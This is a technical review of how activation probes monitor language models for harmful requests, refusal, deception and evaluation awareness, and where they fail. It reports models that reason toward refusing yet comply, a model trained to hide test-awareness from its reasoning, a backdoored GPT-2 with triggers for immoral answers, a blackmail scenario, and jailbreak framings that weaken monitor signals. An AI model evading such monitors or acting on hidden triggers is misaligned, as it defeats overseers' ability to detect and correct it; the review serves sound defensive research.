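Distinguishing these would require a native probe for framed prompts, trained on the last token of harmful and harmless requests in the same kinds of framing and tested on framing not used in training. If it worked, developers could keep reading the last token and would only need more varied training data; otherwise, they would have to read other tokens or use a nonlinear probe. The original probe's AUROC on the same prompts would show how much of the problem is a shift. XSTest can't show this because its prompts have no framing.

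Doda didn't train such a probe. The results are good evidence that training on plain requests isn't enough, but they don't show that the last token is the wrong position to probe.

### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

The prompt's last token may mainly encode what the model is about to do, rather than what the user has asked for. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared it with the last token of the user's instruction, which comes just before the closing template tokens. They had noticed that chat models refuse harmful instructions much less often without those template tokens. The whole instruction is available at both positions, so something relevant to refusal must happen between them.

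The model usually refuses harmful instructions and follows harmless ones, so most prompts can't be used to tell harmfulness and refusal apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the model's mistakes, which were harmful instructions that it followed and harmless ones that it refused. They checked whether the activations for each kind of mistake were closer to the cluster for refused harmful instructions or the cluster for followed harmless ones.

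Harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused clustered with prompts of the same harmfulness at the last token of the instruction, but with prompts that got the same response at the last token of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found no clustering by harmfulness at the other nearby positions they examined. Moving a probe by a few tokens could therefore change what it measures, even though the model has read the same instruction.

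The directions also differ in Llama 2, where Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness direction at one position and the refusal direction at the other. Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless instruction makes the model refuse it. To separate the two, they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No".

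When asked whether a request to make a cake is harmful, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The second result proves little by itself, because a direction that simply promotes negative words would also produce "No". But for a request to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the correct answer, "Certainly", to "No". The refusal direction seems to affect how the model replies more than how it judges the request. When a reader objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, the researchers replied that the direction mostly encodes a tendency to produce refusal words.

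This may explain Doda's misses. A probe trained on plain requests at the last token could learn to detect upcoming refusals and still catch 95% of harmful requests. Framing of this kind is meant to stop the model from refusing, so the probe would miss the requests that the model is about to fulfil, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch. Jayabahu's probe for the secret bit failed in a similar way, because two labels that always agreed in training no longer did in use.

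If the explanation is correct, the misses should be concentrated among prompts that the model goes on to answer. This would be easy to test, but Doda reports the probes' scores without the models' responses.

If the explanation is right, reading the last token of the instruction should help. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies prompts by their activation at that token. It correctly classified 75% of the harmful requests that had got past Qwen2 through persuasive wording, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to classify requests. They also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between types of risk than the refusal direction does, so a probe at this position may need training data that covers more kinds of harm.

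### Framing that affects both signals

Reading the last token of the instruction won't help if the framing also weakens the harmfulness signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B for three kinds of framing, using only prompts that had elicited a harmful answer. It calculated the two directions from 300 plain harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the two positions Zhao and colleagues had used.

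| Kind of framing | Harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction | Refusal signal at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | Present | Weakened |
| Rewording | Weakened | Present |
| Disguise in another format | Weakened | Weakened |

It makes sense to read both positions because a harmfulness probe would catch the role-play and a refusal probe would catch the rewording. Neither would catch the disguised requests, which looked much like harmless prompts. The rewording also complicates the idea that the last token encodes what the model will do, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present.

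These measurements come from layer 27 of 32. The harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar between layers 20 and 28. A refusal probe from a middle layer may therefore also pick up a good deal of harmfulness, while one from a late layer would separate the two better. Advice about which token to read should also specify the layer.

Chua and colleagues conclude that the model fails to recognise some framed requests as harmful. However, they measured activations along directions taken from plain prompts, so their result has the same gap as Doda's. A weak signal along those directions could mean that the model missed the harm, or that it encodes harm differently inside framing. A native probe, here one trained on framed prompts, would again help to distinguish the two. The signals also reappeared, to varying degrees, once the model began writing a harmful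 answer, so probes could also target the response.

### Which tokens of a response to average

Probing a response also requires choosing token positions, as well as how many tokens to combine. An informal experiment from September 2026 shows how much this can matter. The experimenter trained probes on the role-playing scenarios of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and tested them on 912 responses, some deliberately wrong, to multiple-choice questions. A 70-billion-parameter model wrote the responses, and the probes read the activations of a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed them.

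One probe used the average activation over the whole response, in both training and testing, and the other used the average over the last four tokens. The experimenter also replaced each response with a fixed sentence that stated only the chosen answer. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

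With averaging over the whole response, the probe ranked most deceptive answers below honest ones, which looks like a reversed sign. With averaging over the last four tokens, the ranking was slightly better than chance. Switching to the fixed sentence helped one probe and hurt the other, so the two ways of averaging could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the response format caused the poor rankings.

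The experiment doesn't show why the reversal occurred. Each way of averaging had its own probe, so the difference could come from training, testing or both. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning on which a response's label was based. The source of a question alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.946, so any of the four scores may partly reflect the subject of the questions. An AUROC for a deception probe means little unless the researcher also reports which tokens the probe averaged.

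### Fixed positions in generated code

Computer code is useful for studying position because tests can decide whether a program is correct. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, trained probes on the last layer of four models to predict whether a program would pass its tests. Most probes were ensembles of decision trees rather than linear, though small neural networks did about equally well. On LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems, the AUROCs at four positions were as follows.

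| Model | First token of response | First token of code | Last token of code | Last token of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.863 | 0.880 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.780 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.857 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 0.798 | 0.829 | 0.891 | 0.862 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.817 | 0.843 | 0.854 | 0.845 |

Probes usually do better at later positions, as expected, since they can use more of the program. The high scores at the first token are more surprising. The model has written almost nothing by then, so the probe can't be detecting mistakes in the code. It presumably estimates how hard the problem is for the model, which means that probes at different positions predict the same label from different evidence. A probe trained at the start of a response and applied at the end would be affected by this change as well as by any change in direction.

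Klassert also tested whether using more tokens would help. Combining the first and last tokens brought no consistent gain. A recurrent neural network that read the activations of the whole program did worse than the best single token for all four models on LiveCodeBench. On BigCodeBench, whose problems require software libraries, it did better for only one model. When it read only the ends of lines and the final token, it beat the best single token for three of the four models on BigCodeBench, but by less than 0.03. These results suggest that a sequence model's advantage may shrink against a properly trained single-token probe. They don't contradict Doda's results with the sequence model, because Klassert's single-token probes were trained on the task and position where they were tested, while Doda's probe was tested on a kind of prompt absent from its training.

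Klassert also trained a single probe to work at many positions. For each program, Klassert drew one training token at random from a window at the end of the response, then tested the probe on other random draws from a window of the same size. With a window covering the final 0.1% of the response, AUROC on LiveCodeBench was between 0.84 and 0.90. Extending the window to the final 5% lowered AUROC by about 0.05. When the window ran from the first token of code to the end of the response, AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.82.

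A probe can therefore learn to work at arbitrary positions, with some loss in performance. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because a token in the middle of a program comes before any mistake in the second half. The loss within the final 5% is harder to explain this way, since most of the program is already there, and it may reflect differences in how the model encodes correctness from token to token. Native probes for each position would separate the two effects. Klassert also tested each probe only on the window it was trained on, so the experiment doesn't show how a probe trained only on the last token would perform in the middle of a program.

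## Transfer between prompt, reasoning and answer

Applying a probe trained on prompts to a model's reasoning, without retraining it, tests whether its detection of harmful intent transfers. A native probe, trained on the reasoning itself, tests whether harmful intent is readable there. Predicting a harmful answer from the reasoning is a separate task, because the labels come from an answer the model hasn't yet written when the probe reads the activations.

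Researchers often test one of these questions but discuss another. In a common design, they train a new probe at each of several points in the reasoning and plot performance by position. If performance is high throughout, the information is present at all of those points, but its direction may still change, as with probes fitted separately at each layer. In another design, researchers train one probe on tokens from the whole reasoning and then score it by position. This can show that a single probe works throughout the reasoning, but not that training on only one part would have produced it.

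### From labelled text to a model's own reasoning

*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk et al., 2026) comes fairly close to a transfer test. It uses activations from the prompt and reasoning of seven reasoning models (4 to 32 billion parameters) to predict whether the final answer will be harmful. The probes are nonlinear. A small neural network transforms each activation, max-pooling keeps the highest value of each resulting coordinate across tokens, and a linear classifier is applied to the result. A further probe layer combines the outputs from several layers of the model.

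They trained these probes on four kinds of text. The first was a template for asking the model whether a labelled example from an existing dataset is harmful, and the second was a version of that template containing only a response. The third was the same kind of labelled data without the template. The fourth was the model's own prompts and reasoning, labelled by whether its answer was harmful. Only the fourth gives a native probe. For comparison, they also trained probes that read only the last token. Averaging their results over the seven models gives these AUROCs.

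| Training text | Last token | Max-pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Template | 0.705 | 0.921 |
| Template, response only | 0.533 | 0.878 |
| Messages without a template | 0.787 | 0.940 |
| The model's own reasoning | 0.855 | 0.960 |
| All four | 0.720 | 0.925 |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude from the last row that pooling is essential. The other rows suggest that much of the last-token probe's poor performance comes from a failure to transfer. Training it on the model's own reasoning instead of the template raises its AUROC by 0.15, while the max-pooled probe gains only 0.04. This may be because the template ends just before the model says whether the text is harmful, so the last activation there has to summarise harmfulness, whereas the last activation in a chain of reasoning does not.

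They also conclude that templates work nearly as well as real reasoning, so developers can skip the expensive step of generating and labelling traces. With max-pooling, this holds for the five Llama and Qwen models, where template probes average 0.954 and native probes, which are trained on real reasoning, average 0.965. On the two Gemma 4 models, however, template probes reach only 0.84, compared with 0.95 for native probes. With average pooling, both kinds of probe score about 0.93 on Gemma. Evidently the signal carries over to real reasoning in Gemma too, but max-pooling somehow loses some of it.

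Because the pooled probes use the prompt as well as the reasoning, their success could come largely from the prompt. But harmfulness detection improved gradually as Chrabąszcz and colleagues included more of the reasoning, so the reasoning also contributes. A test on the reasoning alone would measure transfer more cleanly.

These AUROCs also don't show whether a threshold carries over from one phase to another, and there is reason to doubt that it does. *Rotate2Think* (2026) compared the average direction of a model's representations of its input with the average direction during reasoning, and found a mean cosine of 0.66 across models and benchmarks. Within each phase, the vectors clustered tightly around that phase's average. Unless a probe direction is at right angles to the difference between the two averages, its scores will be higher on average in one phase than in the other.

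### Following the score through the reasoning

A probe can also score every token in turn, and Chrabąszcz and colleagues call the resulting curve a trajectory. The single-token probe's score changed by an average of 0.26 between consecutive tokens, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could flag a response at one token but not at the next.

The pooled curves are far smoother, partly because of how pooling is calculated. Late in a long text, one more token barely changes a running average. A running maximum can't fall, although the output of a classifier applied to it can rise or fall. Smooth curves are useful in a monitor, but they don't show that the model's internal states are steady.

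Chrabąszcz and colleagues then calculated features of each trajectory, such as its average, its slope, how long it stayed high and how much it jumped where the prompt ends and the reasoning begins. A second classifier used these features to predict whether the answer would be harmful. The researchers tested 112 combinations of model, training data and test data. In the 34 where the original probe had an AUROC below 0.70, the second classifier raised the AUROC by 0.217 on average.

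The average combines models on which the original probes worked with models on which they failed, and the largest gains came from the second group. In one comparison, probes trained on the WildGuardMix dataset scored the reasoning of models responding to another dataset, Aegis. Adding a trajectory classifier also trained on WildGuardMix raised the average AUROC from 0.769 to 0.816 on the five Llama and Qwen models. On the two Gemma models, it rose from 0.307 to 0.802 and from 0.462 to 0.835. Gemma's original scores were below chance, but reversing them would have given only 0.693 and 0.538, so the trajectory classifier did more than correct reversed predictions.

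Training the second classifier on Aegis itself raised the average for the Llama and Qwen models to 0.888. Adapting a monitor this way takes little compute but requires labelled examples from the new dataset, which the original probe never had.

For harmfulness, the most useful features described where the score ended up, especially its final value and the ratio of that value to its maximum. For mistakes in mathematics, the useful features described how erratic the score was, and the first 5% of the reasoning was nearly enough. The hardest cases for a monitor that reads text are those in which the reasoning looks safe but the answer is harmful, which make up 3% to 12% of the total. The original probe and the trajectory classifier each detected roughly 40% of these cases at a false positive rate of 5%.

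### An answer held at a few tokens

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer while it was still reasoning. They gave multiple-choice questions with four options to two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance at every layer and position. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far, worked well. On general-knowledge questions, they often predicted the answer almost from the start of the reasoning.

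Boppana and colleagues suggest that the model updates its belief at specific tokens, so an arbitrary token is unlikely to hold the answer. The failure of the linear probes would also fit a changing code, in which every token holds the answer but the direction keeps turning. The success of the attention probes helps to decide between the two. In its simplest form, an attention probe calculates

score = a₁(w · x₁) + a₂(w · x₂) + …

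The x's are the activations, the a's are attention weights that add up to 1, and w is the same for every token. If each token encoded the answer in its own direction, a single w could detect it at few of them, whatever the attention weights. The result therefore suggests that a few tokens encode the answer, all in roughly the same direction.

A rough calculation shows why this would make an ordinary linear probe fail. Suppose 5% of tokens reveal the answer perfectly and the rest reveal nothing. A linear probe tested on random tokens would be right on the informative 5% and, by guessing, on a quarter of the other 95%. Its accuracy would be about 29%, barely better than the 25% expected by chance.

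A changing code could still exist at the tokens that the attention probe ignores. One could test this by training an ordinary linear probe on only the tokens with the highest attention weights, and separate probes on other kinds of token, such as the ends of sentences. If only a few tokens hold the answer, the first probe should work and the others should fail.

Boppana and colleagues also cut the reasoning short and prompted the model to answer at once. On the general-knowledge questions, the model could often give its eventual answer long before the reasoning text revealed it, so the information was available through attention even when the latest token may not have held it. The early prompt resembles the neutral stimulus that Stokes proposed for finding hidden memories in the brain.

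On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both methods began near chance and improved gradually. Here the early scores were probably low because the model had not yet worked out the answer. A low score at the start of the reasoning can therefore have different causes for easy and hard questions, even with the same model and probe.

The attention probes were trained on stretches of random length, each beginning at the start of the reasoning, so their training data covered every length. The curves show how well one shared probe works at each position. They don't test transfer from the prompt to the reasoning, or from the beginning of the reasoning to the end.

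### Directions that hold throughout the reasoning

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, tested linear probes on a new kind of reasoning without retraining them. The researchers had Llama 3.1 8B solve school mathematics problems in a fixed format, with steps labelled "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and trained the probes to identify each step from the activation just before its label. They then dropped the format instructions and applied the same probes to the model's new solutions.

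At the best layer for each step, the probes had accuracies between 0.83 and 0.93, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.59. The model still wrote "Step" labels in almost two thirds of its free-form solutions, but the best-layer accuracies stayed above 0.84 when Sun and colleagues excluded those solutions. The probe directions evidently still worked even though the overall activations differed considerably between the two formats, with an average cosine of only about 0.41.

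This is true transfer, but only within one phase. It also concerns progress through a solution, which is useful for a model to track in any format. It is less clear that a model would encode an intention to deceive as consistently.

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) labelled passages of reasoning with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts or doing arithmetic, and fitted a linear readout to distinguish them. They kept the readout's weights fixed and scored it separately on five sections of the reasoning, from beginning to end. Its AUROC, averaged over the eight operations, was between 0.916 and 0.973 in every section.

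Position did not explain this result. For Qwen3-8B, a probe using a passage's average activation had an AUROC of 0.937, compared with 0.718 for a classifier that knew only where the passage came in the reasoning and 0.849 for the better of two classifiers based on its words. Jeong and colleagues drew training passages from the whole of the reasoning, so they showed that one probe can work throughout it, but not that a probe trained only on the opening would work later. Most of what these probes detect can also be predicted from the words, but a safety probe is most valuable for detecting what the words don't reveal.

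### Signals that fade

The results for refusal are different. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a linear probe on the first token of the reasoning to predict whether the model would ultimately refuse. Across four reasoning models, the probe had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.95, measured separately for harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier given only the token's identity did far worse. They also trained new probes at 20 points in the prompt, which were weak until performance rose sharply near the end.

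Ri and colleagues then measured how far apart refusals and compliant answers were at 100 evenly spaced points in the reasoning. They divided the squared distance between the two class averages by the total variance within the classes:

J = ‖μ(refuse) − μ(comply)‖² / total variance within the classes

J was high at the start, fell through the middle and rose again at the end. It could follow this pattern even if what a probe can read stayed the same throughout, because its denominator adds up variance in all directions, including those unrelated to refusal. The activations probably vary more in the middle because models write about more varied things there, which would lower J.

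Suppose the class averages are 4 apart, with a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. If the total variance in all other directions rises from 100 to 400, J falls from 0.16 to 0.04, but a probe along that line would still have an AUROC of 0.998. Native probes in the middle of the reasoning would show whether the refusal signal weakens there.

The prompt and the early reasoning seem to nearly settle whether the model will refuse, even if a token in the middle of the reasoning is a poor place to read that decision. Ri and colleagues cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and sampled eight answers from that point. They measured disagreement as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals, so 1 means an even split. The average was below 0.2, roughly what one would get if 95% of the answers agreed.

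*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked the score of a trained refusal probe as models reasoned about harmful requests. The score rose and levelled off, then in some models dropped abruptly at the last tokens of the reasoning. The paper interprets the drop as a change of intention from refusing to complying. A fixed probe's score could also drop there because the tokens that close the reasoning differ from ordinary words. But a shift that affects all closing tokens equally would not explain why other models showed little or no drop at the same place, or why cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

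*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* finds that the refusal score falls in the last moments of reasoning, while Ri's study finds that refusals and compliant answers move apart there. These findings can both be true if the score falls mainly when the model is about to comply, since that would separate the two groups more clearly.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studies how models judge sources, applied a difference-of-means probe for a source's methodology before the reasoning and again at the token immediately after it. In both models tested, the signal was much weaker at the later token, though still above chance. This drop could mean that the information had weakened or that the direction encoding it had changed.

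### Being tested and not mentioning it

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when a model takes a prompt to be a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, and to avoid mentioning evaluation in its reasoning. They could then label each answer by whether it contained the sign. They built ten linear probes on the original model, some from contrasting prompts and others from reasoning that mentioned a test, and applied them to the retrained model.

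The best probe had a median AUROC across four benchmarks of 0.661 just before the reasoning and 0.609 at the start of the reasoning. Just before the reasoning, it scored 0.794 on real user conversations and 0.850 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but was near chance on the other two benchmarks, which were designed to study evaluation awareness. Deeper into the reasoning, scores fell close to chance on two of the four benchmarks and ranged from 0.37 to 0.65 on a third.

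BBH was the exception, with some probes scoring near 0.70 late in the reasoning and one scoring 0.86 shortly after the answer began. However, the BBH prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the section sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Any direction that separates the two kinds of prompt will therefore score far above or below 0.5. This may be why a probe built from contrasting prompts scored 0.931 on BBH just before the reasoning and 0.427 at its start, since the model's assessment of whether it was being tested is unlikely to have changed so quickly.

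These are transfer tests, since Donnelly and colleagues fitted no probe to the section sign, but they changed the model and the label as well as the position. The most successful probe came from reasoning that mentions a test, which the retraining suppressed. Training a native probe on the section sign at each position would show whether awareness of being tested becomes unreadable during the reasoning or whether the original model's directions no longer fit it.

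### Misaligned reasoning in six hidden vectors

Some experimental models reason by feeding their own activations back in as the next input instead of writing words. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to reason this way about short moral scenarios, using six hidden vectors before each answer.

Ramjee built two triggers into the model. Training paired the first with immoral reasoning that still ends in a moral answer. The second leads to an immoral answer, but only if the first is also present. With both triggers, 87.6% of answers were immoral, compared with no more than 8.3% with one trigger or none.

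Ramjee trained a separate linear probe on each of the six vectors to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. He then tested whether each probe could distinguish armed prompts, which have only the first trigger, from baseline prompts, which have neither. The answers to both kinds of test prompt are nearly always moral, so a probe that only predicts immoral answers should fail. Each probe was trained and tested on the same vector, so the experiment only tests transfer between trigger conditions.

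| Hidden vector | Armed prompts caught, of 1,000 | Baseline prompts correctly passed, of 1,000 | AUROC in the training comparison | AUROC, armed against baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 887 | 906 | 0.994 | 0.951 |
| Third | 774 | 909 | 0.987 | 0.874 |
| Sixth | 563 | 917 | 0.943 | 0.651 |

Ramjee concludes that the model first plans something immoral and then suppresses it, so that the armed state converges on the baseline state. The third column supports part of this conclusion. The number of baseline prompts passed stayed stable, but it would have changed if all the scores had shifted, so only the scores of the armed prompts shifted.

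The loss could also come from the probes. By the sixth vector, the model is close to answering, and the two conditions used for training lead to different answers. A late probe can therefore learn to detect the coming answer rather than the armed state. Armed and baseline prompts get the same kind of answer, so this probe would miss the armed ones even if the model's state still differed clearly between the two.

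The cosine similarities that Ramjee reports between conditions allow a rough check of both explanations. Assuming all the vectors are equally long, the armed state lies about 84% of the way from the baseline state to the fully triggered one at the first vector, but only 14% of the way at the sixth. The squared distance between armed and baseline also shrinks by about four fifths, so the two states do converge. But only about an eighth of the squared distance that remains at the sixth vector lies along the line from baseline to fully triggered, compared with three quarters at the first. Most of what still distinguishes an armed prompt from baseline is therefore in directions that Ramjee's probes were unlikely to have learned.

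The published figures for the sixth vector also contradict each other. The counts in the table imply an accuracy of 74.0%, but the main results give 58.3% for what should be the same test. If 917 baseline prompts passed, an accuracy of 58.3% would mean catching only about 249 armed prompts, not the 563 in the table. The AUROC of 0.651 fits the lower accuracy better, because the table's counts would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86 if the scores were normally distributed. Both versions show a decline, but its size is uncertain.

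Training a native probe at each vector to distinguish armed from baseline prompts would show how much information is left. Both this probe and the existing ones need a control for the trigger itself. The arming trigger is present in only one class in both training and testing, so the probes could be detecting the trigger rather than immoral reasoning. The other trigger hardly changes the hidden vectors when used alone, but the arming trigger might leave a strong trace.

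Averaging all six vectors gave an AUROC of 0.761, compared with 0.951 for the first vector alone. But Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that pooling helped in every combination in written reasoning. The difference makes sense if the signal appears at unpredictable places in a long text but always comes at the start of a short hidden sequence.

### Predicting the answer before it comes

A developer who could predict a harmful answer from the reasoning could stop the model before it finished. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, tested whether such predictions work on reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model harmful requests, cut its reasoning off after each sentence, had it answer from that point, and recorded whether the answer was safe. Their linear probe read the last layer's activation at the end of a sentence.

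On three benchmarks, the probe for a 7-billion-parameter model had F1 scores between 0.69 and 0.74, while the best text-based method scored between 0.52 and 0.65. F1 combines the share of safe answers that a method finds with the share of its "safe" predictions that are correct. In a test on 60 examples, the probe also beat graduate students and GPT-4.1. The reasoning text misled the students and GPT-4.1, since a model can write that it should refuse and then comply.

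After 20 sentences of reasoning, Chan and colleagues' probe could predict the safety of an answer up to 50 sentences away. They built their data from reasoning cut at every sentence, so the result doesn't test whether a probe trained on complete reasoning transfers to the opening of that reasoning. It also doesn't show that the early reasoning contributed anything, since Ri and colleagues could predict refusal from the first token, before the model had reasoned at all.

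Probes can predict some aspects of a model's response earlier than others. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes on activations from before the reasoning to predict a model's final answer to a question. On all but one dataset, the probes did considerably worse on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model, than on ordinary chat models. Yet Ri and colleagues could predict refusal from the first token in GPT-OSS 20B, among other models. Whether this model will refuse is apparently determined earlier than what it will answer.

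An answer's correctness is harder to predict early in the reasoning. Sun and colleagues found that features of the early steps predicted it with an average AUROC of about 0.63, compared with 0.83 for late steps and 0.87 at the best layer. They fitted separate classifiers to the early and late features, so these figures also measure performance at each position rather than transfer between positions. Early predictions may rely mainly on the problem's difficulty, as in Klassert's experiments on code, while late ones can use the mistakes the model has made.

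*Why2Speak* (2026) points out another weakness of probes read after the reasoning, which is that the activations may contain information copied from the text the model has just written. A match between such a probe and the model's stated reason for a decision therefore doesn't show that the reason existed before the reasoning began. Probes read before the reasoning can't have this problem. The copying matters less when a probe is used for monitoring, but the probe adds little if a classifier that uses less compute could detect the same thing from the text.

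### Inputs that have not arrived

Activations depend only on the text so far, so every probe gives two conversations the same scores up to the point where they first differ. Fomin, David and LeVi confirmed this in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, using two versions of a scenario in which Gemma 3 27B might resort to blackmail. The versions began identically, and their activations were indistinguishable until the first input that differed.

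Chan's result doesn't conflict with this, because no new input arrives between the reasoning and the answer, and the text so far largely determines whether the model refuses. An agent that reads emails or web pages does receive new input as it works. If it would misuse a password only after finding one, a probe might detect that willingness in advance, but not that the next message will contain a password.

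Random sampling also limits how well a probe on the prompt can predict whether the answer will be harmful. Suppose half of all prompts lead to a harmful answer 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. A perfect probe could identify the kind of prompt but not the outcome of each sample. Its AUROC would be 0.90, and more training data would not improve it.

A probe meant to predict what a model will do next can instead detect the subject of the prompt. Fomin and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginning of an unsafe response and probed the last token of that text. They could identify the subject of the prompt with an AUROC of 0.999. Their best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome. When they trained on one subject and tested on another, five of the six combinations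 showed no benefit.

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports a much stronger prediction. Its linear probes read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent doing household tasks in a text-based simulation, and predicted failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. An agent that has lost track of its task may already behave differently three steps before it fails, so the prediction doesn't require knowledge of future inputs. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.939 after the researchers removed everything linearly related to the step number. The probes also generalised to new types of task, which makes it less likely that they had only learned which tasks are hard.

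*Before the Choice* (2026) describes a stricter way to separate a plan from its setting, using pairs of small simulated worlds with two routes each. In one world, the first route leads to a reward and the second to a dead end. The other world swaps these outcomes but keeps the same labels. A probe that responds only to the labels will give the same prediction for both worlds and get one wrong. For a safety probe, the equivalent would be two nearly identical conversations in which one earlier detail determines whether the model goes on to deceive the user.

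## When a direction changes meaning during a conversation

A rotation of more than 90° makes a probe rank the two classes the wrong way round, but the same thing can happen without any direction inside the model moving. Suppose a probe's score depends on whether an answer is true, t, and on whether it is the answer the conversation calls for, f. Each is either 1 or −1:

s = αt + βf

A conversation ordinarily calls for true answers, so t = f, and true answers score 2(α + β) higher than false ones. When it calls for false answers, f = −t and the gap becomes 2(α − β). With α = 1 and β = 3, the gap falls from 8 to −4, even though the model encodes both properties exactly as before.

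Added context often has milder effects. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, compared the direction from false to true with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were almost at right angles in early layers and more similar in middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the model knew turned the direction more than passages that agreed with it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports that even irrelevant context can change a sentence's score considerably.

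### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, looked for reversals within a single conversation. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes/no questions about basic science and about the model itself, with "yes" correct for half of them. They gave the model each question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No", and read the activation at the answer, which let them score answers the model would not have given. To find a factuality direction, they fitted a logistic regression on 90% of the questions, asked with no preceding context.

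They summarised the probe's performance on a set of questions with a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the other answer. A shift that affects both answers equally cancels in the subtraction. A tendency to score "Yes" above "No" also cancels, because it raises the difference on half of the questions and lowers it on the other half. A negative margin therefore means that false answers score higher overall, though a few extreme questions could be responsible, since the margin is a sum.

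In the first test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the two examples that follow, the model says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun. The margin on held-out science questions shrank after the announcement and was negative after the examples. A direction separating ethical from unethical answers reversed in the same way. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, with more noise.

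Gemma's own accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0% to 11.8% on opposite day, so the probe may have been detecting the required answer all along. To prevent this, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training data, labelled by the facts. The f in the formula above then no longer predicts the label, so the regression has to rely on t. They used the resulting direction in their main experiments.

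### Reversal on the topic of conversation

The next test used two longer conversations. One was a published dialogue about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers replayed both as though it had and asked their test questions at successive points.

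The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same throughout, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic turned negative in both cases. The model's answers changed similarly.

| Gemma's accuracy on questions about | No context | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
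| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The labels for consciousness are disputable because they count denying subjective experience as the factual answer. The chakras conversation is less open to this objection, and its reversal was at least as clear.

The opposite-day repair made little difference here: a direction trained without it gave similar results. The choice of layer didn't explain the reversal either. The reversal appeared in the first layers where the probe could detect factuality, around layers 24 to 26 of 62, and continued through the later layers.

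A developer could easily miss this kind of failure. If they tested the probe on a few general facts halfway through a conversation, it would seem to work normally, even though its output was reversed on the topic under discussion.

### What triggers the reversal

Lampinen and colleagues found that the scores reversed in much the same way whether they replayed the whole consciousness dialogue or repeated only the user's side and let Gemma write its own replies.

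In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the scores for questions about consciousness swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The researchers also extended the chakras conversation with one exchange in which the user says that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakras partly recovered but stayed below zero. Unexpectedly, the margin on general facts also fell. The model still answered 94.8% of those questions correctly, so the margin does not simply reflect what the model will answer.

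Stories had a much weaker effect than the conversations did. After the model had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its scores for related questions barely moved. A story about a language model that becomes conscious moved them somewhat more.

The reversals were also somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 than in the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion model showed little change. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may be worse at using context. Whatever the reason, a probe that holds up on a small model may fail on a larger one.

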